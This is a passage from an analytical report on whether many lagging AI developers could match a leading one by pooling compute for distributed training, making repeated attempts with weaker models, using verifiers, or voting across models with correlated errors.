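
The example favours the leader in one respect by assuming it can use all of its compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its products to around a billion users. A leader that could free only half would face a ratio of 27. But in an emergency, it might be able to interrupt its services faster than a thousand separate organisations could interrupt theirs.

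The ratio could also fall quickly. In a scenario from Epoch, the top two developers start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If the leader is one of the two and holds half of their compute, its share rises from 10 to 20 to about 40 percent, and the ratio falls from 13.5 to 6 to about 2.3. Epoch calls the calculation naive, and chip production may not keep up with such growth, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025.

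The leader also runs many agents of its own. If half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 ran a single model, and each instance needed 20 H100-equivalents, OpenAI could run more than 40,000 instances, and one instance can usually serve several agents at once. The contest is therefore between two large groups of agents, one perhaps 13.5 times as large as the other. The leader can also use any method that improves results by running many agents in parallel.

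### How training over slow links works

The many could pool their compute to train a better model instead of making more attempts with last year's. This would be difficult because their computers are far apart.

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model. At every step, each group processes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of how much to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups exchange and average their gradients, then all make the same change before starting the next step. Because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, this requires very fast connections. Epoch AI calculated that over ordinary home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. Training would require about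 235,000 exchanges and take around 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. Every site starts with the same weights and its own part of the data, and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500. It then works out how far its weights have moved from the starting point. With *M* sites, common starting weights θ, and weights θₘ at site *m* after the local steps, the average movement is

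Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

The sites use this average to update the common weights, then begin the next round. Each update also keeps some of the direction of earlier ones, which gives much better models than plain averaging. With 500 local steps per round, the sites send 500 times less data than in ordinary training, but the resulting model is slightly worse because each site trains its copy without the others' updates during a round.

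Later methods also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It rounded each of these to two bits and added 12 bits for its position, which cut a block from the usual 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next update, so a small change that pointed in the same direction round after round would eventually be sent.

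The sites need not run at the same speed. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the chips into independent groups and had a central program merge updates from whichever groups were ready, after a short wait for slower ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system with eight groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. Models of up to nine billion weights trained this way did about as well on benchmarks as ordinarily trained ones.

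Two of their other tests are relevant to a coalition. In one, they mixed two generations of chips, and no group had to wait for a slower one. In the other, they started with four groups and borrowed twelve more for half the computation, as a coalition might do with machines that are idle at night. Training took 38 percent less time, with no loss of quality. However, all of this happened on roughly a thousand real chips belonging to one company. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), sites replace the exact averaging with an approximate exchange that keeps their copies close to one another, which makes training more robust when connections fail.

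Members whose machines cannot hold a whole large model could each hold part of it. The company Pluralis Research has trained a model with eight billion weights this way. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, is easier to share out because each machine can make its attempts with a copy that is a few updates old. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for its INTELLECT-2 run, with four times as much compute going to making attempts as to updating the weights. Much of a lagging coalition's scattered hardware would be suited to making attempts.

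### The largest joint runs

Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B was the largest training run over the internet when they published it in March 2026. They compared it with two earlier internet runs and with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test on academic subjects.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Trained over the internet | MMLU score |
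|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Yes | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Yes | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Yes | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | No | 65.6 |

At most 20 sites contributed to each Covenant round, typically with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and at least 70 sites took part over the whole run. A round consisted of 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, over links that uploaded no more than 110 megabits per second. The project therefore lost only about 5 percent of its time to slow connections, while INTELLECT-1 had lost about 18 percent.

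The run was still tiny by frontier standards. Even if each B200 counted as three H100s, 20 sites with eight chips each would have had 480 H100-equivalents, less than one three-thousandth of OpenAI's total. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for the whole run. Moonshot alone used twelve times as much to train Kimi K2.5, by Epoch's estimate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a little old-fashioned by 2026.

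BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) describes a plan by the network behind Covenant-72B to train a model about fourteen times as large. Covenant-72B shows that slow links are no obstacle at its size, but it is weak evidence about a run thousands of times larger.

### How far joint training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on training over the internet and concluded that a frontier model could probably be trained this way. With stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections. Larger models also need more data, so that run would have used about 64 times as much compute.

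Epoch was much less confident that anyone could assemble the machines. The largest joint training runs at the time used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. They had been growing 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubted that the growth would last that long. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 required. The money invested in Bitcoin's network, about $30 billion, would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site, which could do 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough to train a frontier model. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network would need to offer a comparable reward.

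If the many are willing to act together, as assumed here, this obstacle disappears. They already own the machines, most of them in large data centres, and would only have to agree to use them. Dividing the work between sites would still make training less efficient. Epoch calculated from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site for the same result. On the same trend, a thousand sites would need nearly four times as much, so a coalition of that size with 2.7 times the leader's compute would do worse than the leader even if its methods were equally good.

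The many should therefore train at a few very large sites rather than at every member's own site. With eight groups, Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss, so Epoch's figure may be too pessimistic for small numbers of sites. Fast private links would help further. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which is more than five times OpenAI's entire capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

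### Whether a joint model would catch the leader

In the running example, the many can use 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 2.7 times as much compute as the leader. This calculation leaves out the factor of five for attempts that take less compute, because that factor applies to running a model, not to training one.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less of it. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer using year-old methods needs three times the leader's compute to train an equally good model. A joint effort using those methods with 2.7 times the leader's compute would then have 2.7 / 3 = 0.9 of the leader's effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the quality of the methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would have 0.45. The table extends the calculation to shorter lags.

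| Efficiency gain per year | Methods 4 months old | Methods 8 months old | Methods 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 times | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Both rates of gain are assumptions, and comparisons between finished models do little to narrow them down. Kimi K2.5's elevenfold reduction in compute relative to GPT-5 would imply a far faster rate than either, but the figure for GPT-5 is speculative and distillation may account for some of the reduction. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B nearly three years later with a little over half the compute, which would imply a far slower rate. But its developers were testing a network and may not have used the best methods available.

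A lag in capability also need not mean an equal lag in methods. A company may be a year behind mainly because it has had too few chips, and a joint run would then help it a great deal. Secret methods are more of a problem, because a company cannot get them by adding chips. The second-best laboratory's knowledge could therefore be worth more to the coalition than its chips. If that laboratory joined, shared everything it knew, and was only two months behind in its methods, the joint effort would have at least twice the leader's effective compute at either rate.

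The leader uses only part of its compute to train any one model. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A coalition that copied proven methods could skip many of those experiments and concentrate on one very large run. But the leader finds its next improvement through such experiments, so a coalition that skipped them would stay behind in methods.

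Large runs also take months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes they last at most three months, and the published figures for Covenant-72B imply about 80 days of continuous work. The many are at no disadvantage from this if both sides start and finish together. If the joint run takes three months longer, the leader's newest model by then will have methods fifteen months ahead instead of twelve. The joint effort's effective compute then falls from 0.9 to 0.68 of the leader's, or from 0.45 to 0.29.

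Training a joint model would also leave the many with fewer machines for everything else until the run finished. If half of their usable compute went into training, the ratio of attempts would fall from 13.5 to 6.75 for those months. A joint model could therefore help them outproduce the leader over several years, but it would come much too late to help against a cyberattack that began during the run.

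### What a single open release achieves

Most of the many do not need a joint training run to improve. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, every organisation that could run it got a better model without sharing chips or agreeing on a plan.

If a thousand holders had equal shares, each would have 0.09 percent of the world's compute, about 1/110 of the leader's share, and none could train anything close to the leader's model alone. In practice, the holders are very unequal. Google DeepMind used almost as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so if one of the two is the leader and the other publishes its best model, the many gain a system near the frontier. Pooling compute for training is worthwhile only if the joint model would be clearly better than one the strongest member could train and release alone. A joint run also requires many owners to keep cooperating, whereas a single owner can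 decide to release its model openly.

### What a joint project of states would cost

Governments could organise a joint run more easily than a thousand companies could, since they can raise the money and legally require companies to take part. The sums are large, but a group of rich countries could afford them. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is roughly 0.05 percent of the world's yearly economic output.

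At Epoch's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt, a 10-gigawatt project would cost around $300 billion. OpenAI is planning on that scale and forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. A single $30 billion site could still train a frontier model by 2025 standards, but it would have only about half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of that year. Even a project with enough money could not buy its chips immediately. The hourly price of using an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026 by May, and Epoch thought purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

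The coalition's computing power also depends heavily on whether American companies take part. The five largest owners of compute are all American, so a coalition without them could draw on at most 29 percent of the world's total, and some of that belongs to other American firms. If it could use 30 percent of its machines, as in the running example, it would have at most 0.87 times the leader's compute, instead of 2.7 times. If its methods were also a year old and efficiency triples each year, its effective compute would be at most 0.29 times the leader's.

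## Repeated attempts by a weaker model

A joint model would take months to train, so until then the owners of the lagging systems would have to use what they already have. The simplest way to get better results from many copies is to give them all the same task and keep any attempt that succeeds. This works only if a weaker system's failures are partly due to chance and someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

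### The number of attempts needed

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Coverage is the share of tasks in a set that at least one of k attempts solves. A system that succeeds 25% of the time needs three attempts for at least an even chance of solving a task, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69.

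How often a weaker system succeeds depends on how far the task exceeds its 50% time horizon. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, suggested the simplest rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time that a task contains. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work then has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length L and a horizon of h, the chance of success is

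p = 2^(−L/h),

so doubling the length squares the chance of success.

Suppose a task is as long as the leader's horizon. If horizons double every four months, the task is two, four or eight times as long as the horizon of a system that is 4, 8 or 12 months behind. These systems succeed in 25, 6.25 and 0.39 percent of their attempts, respectively, so they need 3, 11 and 178 attempts to match the leader's 50 percent chance of success in one attempt. In the running example, the lagging systems together make 13.5 attempts for each one the leader makes, which is enough for a lag of up to about eight and a half months but far too few for a year.

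The result for a one-year lag depends heavily on the doubling time. A system a year behind would need 7 attempts if horizons doubled every seven months, 16 if they doubled every five and a half months, and about 1,200 if they doubled every three and a half months.

METR fits a different curve to its data. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

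p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86. On this curve, a weaker system does much better on long tasks, and even a system a year behind needs only five attempts.

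| Lag | Success per attempt, constant failure rate | Attempts to reach 50% | Success per attempt, logistic curve | Attempts to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 3 | 36% | 2 |
| 8 months | 6.25% | 11 | 23% | 3 |
| 12 months | 0.39% | 178 | 14% | 5 |

The curves differ even more on harder tasks. If a task is twice as long as the leader's horizon, a constant failure rate gives the leader a 25 percent chance of success, and a system a year behind needs almost 19,000 attempts to match that chance. On the logistic curve, the lagging system never needs more than about six attempts for each of the leader's, however long the task is.

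### Whether failure is bad luck

Ord originally found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter fewer. He dropped the idea in February 2026 because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that every model Hamilton examined did better on tasks beyond its 50% horizon than a constant rate predicts. Hamilton used a third type of curve, but METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better. The higher success rate on these longer tasks seems to favor the weaker systems, since they would need 5 attempts instead of 178.

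However, each curve gives only an average success rate over many tasks of the same length. On the logistic curve, a system a year behind succeeds in about one attempt in seven. If it has a one-in-seven chance on every task of that length, five attempts at each are enough to solve half of them. But the average would be the same if the system always solved one task in seven and always failed the other six. More attempts would then leave its coverage at one in seven.

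Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no amount of data on single attempts can show which of these is closer to the truth. Tasks that each have a constant failure rate can produce a logistic curve with β of 1 or less if the rate differs between tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Distinguishing luck from difficulty requires repeated runs of the same task, which METR has, since each model typically attempts each task eight times.

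A system that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. That figure would have been about 60 percent if a system's chance of success depended only on the length of the task.

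Zhao's method gives an idea of how much this reduces the value of extra attempts. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task and the same for all tasks, two runs of a task would both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. For the strongest models in METR's newer data, the median estimate of this multiple is only 1.4. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty enough to produce both this figure and the logistic curve, a system a year behind that has failed a task once has only a 4 percent chance of succeeding on its next attempt, instead of 14 percent. The table shows what thirteen attempts would then achieve on tasks that the leader solves half the time.

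| Lag | One attempt | Thirteen attempts, all tasks equally hard | Thirteen attempts, difficulty varying as in Zhao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 36% | Over 99% | 53% |
| 8 months | 23% | 97% | 38% |
| 12 months | 14% | 87% | 24% |

On these figures, many lagging systems would just about make up for a lag of four months, but fall well short at eight or twelve. The estimate is uncertain, because Zhao assumes that the runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, which the data cannot confirm. The result also changes with how METR obtained the human times. On tasks whose times METR estimated instead of measuring, runs agree less, and the same calculation gives a more favourable 36 percent for a lag of a year, still well below the leader's 50 percent. Agreement between two runs also reveals little about the rare task that a system would solve on its hundredth attempt.

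### What experiments with many attempts found

In the best-known experiment, repeated attempts produced large gains, but later attempts added much less than early ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real software faults that a model has to repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, repaired 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, the most allowed for this set. The best system at the time repaired 43 percent with a single attempt.

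The weaker model was also cheaper. With the same surrounding software, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39, and one by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51. This supports the case for combining weaker systems, since a few attempts by a cheap model beat single attempts by more expensive models on a useful task.

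But if every fault had given the DeepSeek model the same 15.9 percent chance, five attempts would have solved 58 percent of them, about twice as many as five attempts actually solved. The model needed 250 attempts to reach that level. The faults evidently varied a great deal in difficulty, as METR's tasks do. Brown and colleagues found that, for many models and sets of problems, coverage rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points.

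Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the same problems, even with 10,000 attempts. More attempts don't help when the chance of success on each is zero, so extra compute can't help lagging systems solve problems that are entirely beyond them.

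All of these models are now old. METR's runs include much newer ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but with far fewer attempts per task. A more recent experiment, in Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), gave 100 school mathematics problems to a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model's single most likely answer was right for 58 of them, and at least one of four further answers was right for 79. When the same model checked the candidate answers and chose one, it got only 62 right, and the gain over 58 could easily be due to chance.

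### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct. To use that answer, the lagging systems need a verifier, meaning anything that tells a correct attempt from a wrong one. In formal mathematics, a proof checker does this almost perfectly. In software, test suites catch only some errors. In many other fields, the only verifier is another model or a person.

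Extra attempts help less when the verifier is weaker. In Brown and colleagues' work, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 found a correct answer to 82.9 percent of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4 percent within 10,000. Methods that chose one answer without knowing the solution, by voting or with a model trained to score answers, improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range.

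A verifier that accepts wrong answers puts a ceiling on what any number of attempts can achieve. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, the verifier accepts every correct answer, and it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the many keep trying until the verifier accepts something, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. The table applies the formula to the success rates from the constant-failure-rate model.

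| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | 4 months behind (25% per attempt) | 8 months behind (6.25%) | 12 months behind (0.39%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 57% | 7% |
| 1% | 97% | 87% | 28% |
| 0.1% | Over 99% | 99% | 80% |

If a test suite passes one wrong answer in twenty, a system a year behind is right only 7 percent of the time when its answer passes, even with unlimited compute, while the leader is right half the time without any tests. On the logistic curve, the lagging system succeeds in 14 percent of its attempts and is right at most 77 percent of the time when its answer passes, so a moderately good verifier would be enough for it to match the leader.

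These figures assume that wrong answers from a weak model are as easy to catch as those from a strong one, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that they are harder to catch. The researchers had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 50 to each task in a similar set. They then ran the solutions that passed the original tests through a much more thorough set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that turned out to be wrong. For several models, this share was so high that even unlimited attempts, checked with the original tests, could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help.

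Wrong answers can also do damage. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. The problems still unsolved after many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts for a weak model was zero. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, because failure is so damaging or the results are hard to check. Many lagging systems could generate thousands of candidate plans for such a task and still have no safe way to choose one.

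A coalition might therefore gain more by spending compute on better checking than on more attempts. In Kaliaperumal's experiment, a simple statistical model estimated how reliable each answer was, partly from how well the four answers agreed. Of the 50 answers rated most reliable, 47 were right. Kaliaperumal designed this analysis after seeing the results, and it didn't increase the number of correct answers, but it would let a coalition act on the reliable half and send the rest to people.

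Checking the work at intermediate stages could reduce the total work even further. With a constant failure rate, a system a year behind faces a task eight times as long as its horizon, and it needs 178 attempts if it has to start over after each failure. If a verifier could check the work at eight evenly spaced points, the system would have an even chance of passing each stage, and up to four attempts per stage would complete all eight about 60 percent of the time. The total work would be at most that of four full attempts. This requires a reliable check at each point, which a long project rarely has, because a bad early decision may look fine until much later.

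### Trading training for running time

We can also judge repeated attempts by how much extra running time makes up for a given amount of training. The cleanest measurements come from the board game Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs of varying size that learned by playing against themselves. Before each move, a program searched possible continuations, up to a limit that Jones varied from 1 to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about 15 times less compute during play to reach the same strength.

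Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The odds are the same in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In such a lottery, a side with 2.7 times the compute, as in the running example, would win 73 percent of the time. But Jones's programs all used the same methods, whereas the lagging systems' methods are out of date.

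In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated the Hex experiment for Epoch AI and found that the trade-off between training and search changes with the level of play. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Strong programs needed about 13 times as much search to make up for a 40-fold cut. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared.

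They also estimated how much inference compute it would take to replace training compute in language models. For most language tasks, they expected that cutting training compute tenfold would take 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. If a model can make many attempts that are easy to check, a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute, but they had seen this only in programming problems and formal proofs. When attempts are hard to check, cutting training compute tenfold takes about 28 times as much inference compute, and making more attempts doesn't reduce it further.

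Those estimates predate reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared how much text newer models generated to reach the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times the training reached with 111,300. He describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but his figures give a factor of about 14. He also found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain amount of text, so there is also a limit to how far generating more text can make up for less training.

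Ord's comparison of inference and reinforcement learning in reasoning models, discussed in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, is more favourable to many lagging systems. In a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The Epoch article warns against strong conclusions because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning is also only one part of training.

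In the running example, a year's lag equals a factor of 15 in training compute if the leading training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient. The Hex and language-model rates are in units of compute, so they already account for a smaller model needing less compute to run, and the many systems' advantage is 2.7 instead of 13.5. That advantage replaces a factor of about 2.3 in training compute at Jones's rate, and about 2 at Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for checking that takes a lot of compute, which would make up for three to four months of the lag. Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, for which 13.5 is the right figure, and his data imply that the many systems could make up for about ten months on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, which is still less than the full year.

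### The leader can also repeat its attempts

The comparison so far has given the leader only one attempt at each task. Giving it more makes no difference if attempts are independent and all tasks of a given length are equally hard, because the coalition gets 13.5 more attempts for each one the leader adds. For example, a second attempt raises the leader's chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. A coalition four months behind then needs 5 attempts instead of 3 to match it, and it can make 27.

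If tasks vary in difficulty as Zhao's estimate implies, repeated attempts favour the leader. It can solve many of the tasks it fails at first, whereas the tasks that the weaker systems still haven't solved after thirteen attempts are more likely to be too hard for them. The table continues the earlier calculation, with the same amount of variation for both sides.

| Attempts by the leader | Attempts by the many | Leader's coverage | Many, 4 months behind | Many, 12 months behind |
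|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 50% | 53% | 24% |
| 2 | 27 | 58% | 56% | 26% |
| 5 | 67 | 64% | 59% | 28% |

The coalition that is four months behind loses its small advantage when the leader tries twice. The differences at that lag are too small to rely on, but the coalition that is a year behind gains only four points from 54 additional attempts.

Tests on real models also suggest that a stronger model benefits at least as much from extra compute on hard problems. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training scored higher at every inference budget. He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger with nine times as much training. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test for agents.

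The leading companies already use extra compute in this way. According to Kaliaperumal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone and 91.9 percent in a mode that assigns several agents to each task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected developers to sell model versions that are cheap to run and keep more compute-intensive versions for themselves or a few customers. In that case, the leading model's published scores understate the performance that the lagging systems would have to match.

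## Combining different models by voting and averaging

Often there is no verifier. The many could then ask several models the same question and accept the most common answer, or average the models' estimates. In the running example, they can generate about thirteen answers for each one the leader generates. How much those answers help depends on how often the models are right and how often they make the same mistakes.

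### The jury theorem

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of equally reliable voters who choose between two options. It has two conditions: each voter is right more often than not, and the voters' errors are independent. If each of n voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

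Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. With p above one half, this probability approaches certainty as n grows. Thirteen voters who are each right 60 percent of the time reach 77 percent together, and 101 such voters reach 98 percent. Below one half, the theorem works in reverse. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of thirteen is right only 23 percent of the time.

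The lagging systems would often succeed less than half the time on the tasks that matter. On a task as long as the leader's horizon, a system four months behind succeeds in 25 to 36 percent of its attempts. Voting can still work when a question has many possible answers. If 30 percent of the models give the right answer and the rest split evenly over ten wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. It loses if most of the wrong votes go to the same answer.

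### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Correlation measures how far mistakes coincide. It is 0 if one model's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among n equally good models with an average pairwise correlation of r:

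p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For independent models, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The correlated models' votes are therefore as steady as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this number stays below 1/r, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

| Correlation of errors | 13 models are worth | 1,000 models are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,000 | None |
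| 0.1 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula describes how steady a vote is, which differs from how accurate it is. *Odds Law* shows that voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never push the models below an even chance on any question. Where they do, the majority is wrong no matter how many models vote. Suppose each model is right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest, for an overall score of 68 percent. Thirteen independent voters with that score would reach 91 percent, but thirteen of these models reach just under 80 percent, and even a million would not exceed 80.

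*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates a similar ceiling for models whose errors come partly from a shared source and partly from each model's own. If each model is right 70 percent of the time and the shared source accounts for a tenth of the variation, voting can reach at most 95 percent accuracy, however many models vote. If the shared source accounts for half, the limit is 77 percent, so a single leading model that scores 80 percent would beat any number of them.

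### How alike the mistakes are

Measured correlations are closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the 1,000 items in the main set, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. Independent voters with the same error rates, on items of the same difficulty, would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

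On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of counting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. However, the right answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share.

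Voting did no better on legal questions, which have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and the most popular answer is least trustworthy when models share errors in this way.

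Errors were most correlated in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between AI models. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors. The human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were much more accurate as a group than the best of these models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. It compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60 percent on the first, where random choice would give 33 percent, and 42 percent on the second, where it would give 13 percent. These are rates of agreement and can't be used as r in the formula. Models agreed more if they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size. More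 accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, lagging systems will gain less from voting as they improve.

Models probably share mistakes partly because developers train them on much the same public text. Distillation should add to the problem, since two models that learn from one teacher's answers can both pick up its mistakes. Shared mistakes put the lagging models at a disadvantage only when the frontier system avoids them, so the ones they learn from the frontier system itself, which it also makes, don't matter in the comparison.

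A thousand organisations that all downloaded the same open-weight model have even less variety than these panels. Their copies' answers may differ by chance from run to run, but the copies have the same gaps in knowledge. Kohli found that the first five of his nine models supplied 90 percent of the independence of all nine. A coalition would probably gain more from a vote among five different models than from a vote among a thousand copies of the best one.

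Variety can also come from the input. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sorted speakers at council meetings using the same model but different examples or context. Their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

The same work tried a stricter rule, which accepts a label only if two classifiers agree. A coalition could use this rule to check answers. Suppose each of two checkers passes every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both pass only 0.25 percent of wrong answers. For a system a year behind with a constant failure rate, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 7 percent with one checker to 61 percent with two. But if the second checker also passes half of the wrong answers that the first passed, the share rises only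 to 14 percent. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking another model's answers tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, which is a reason to expect something like the second case.

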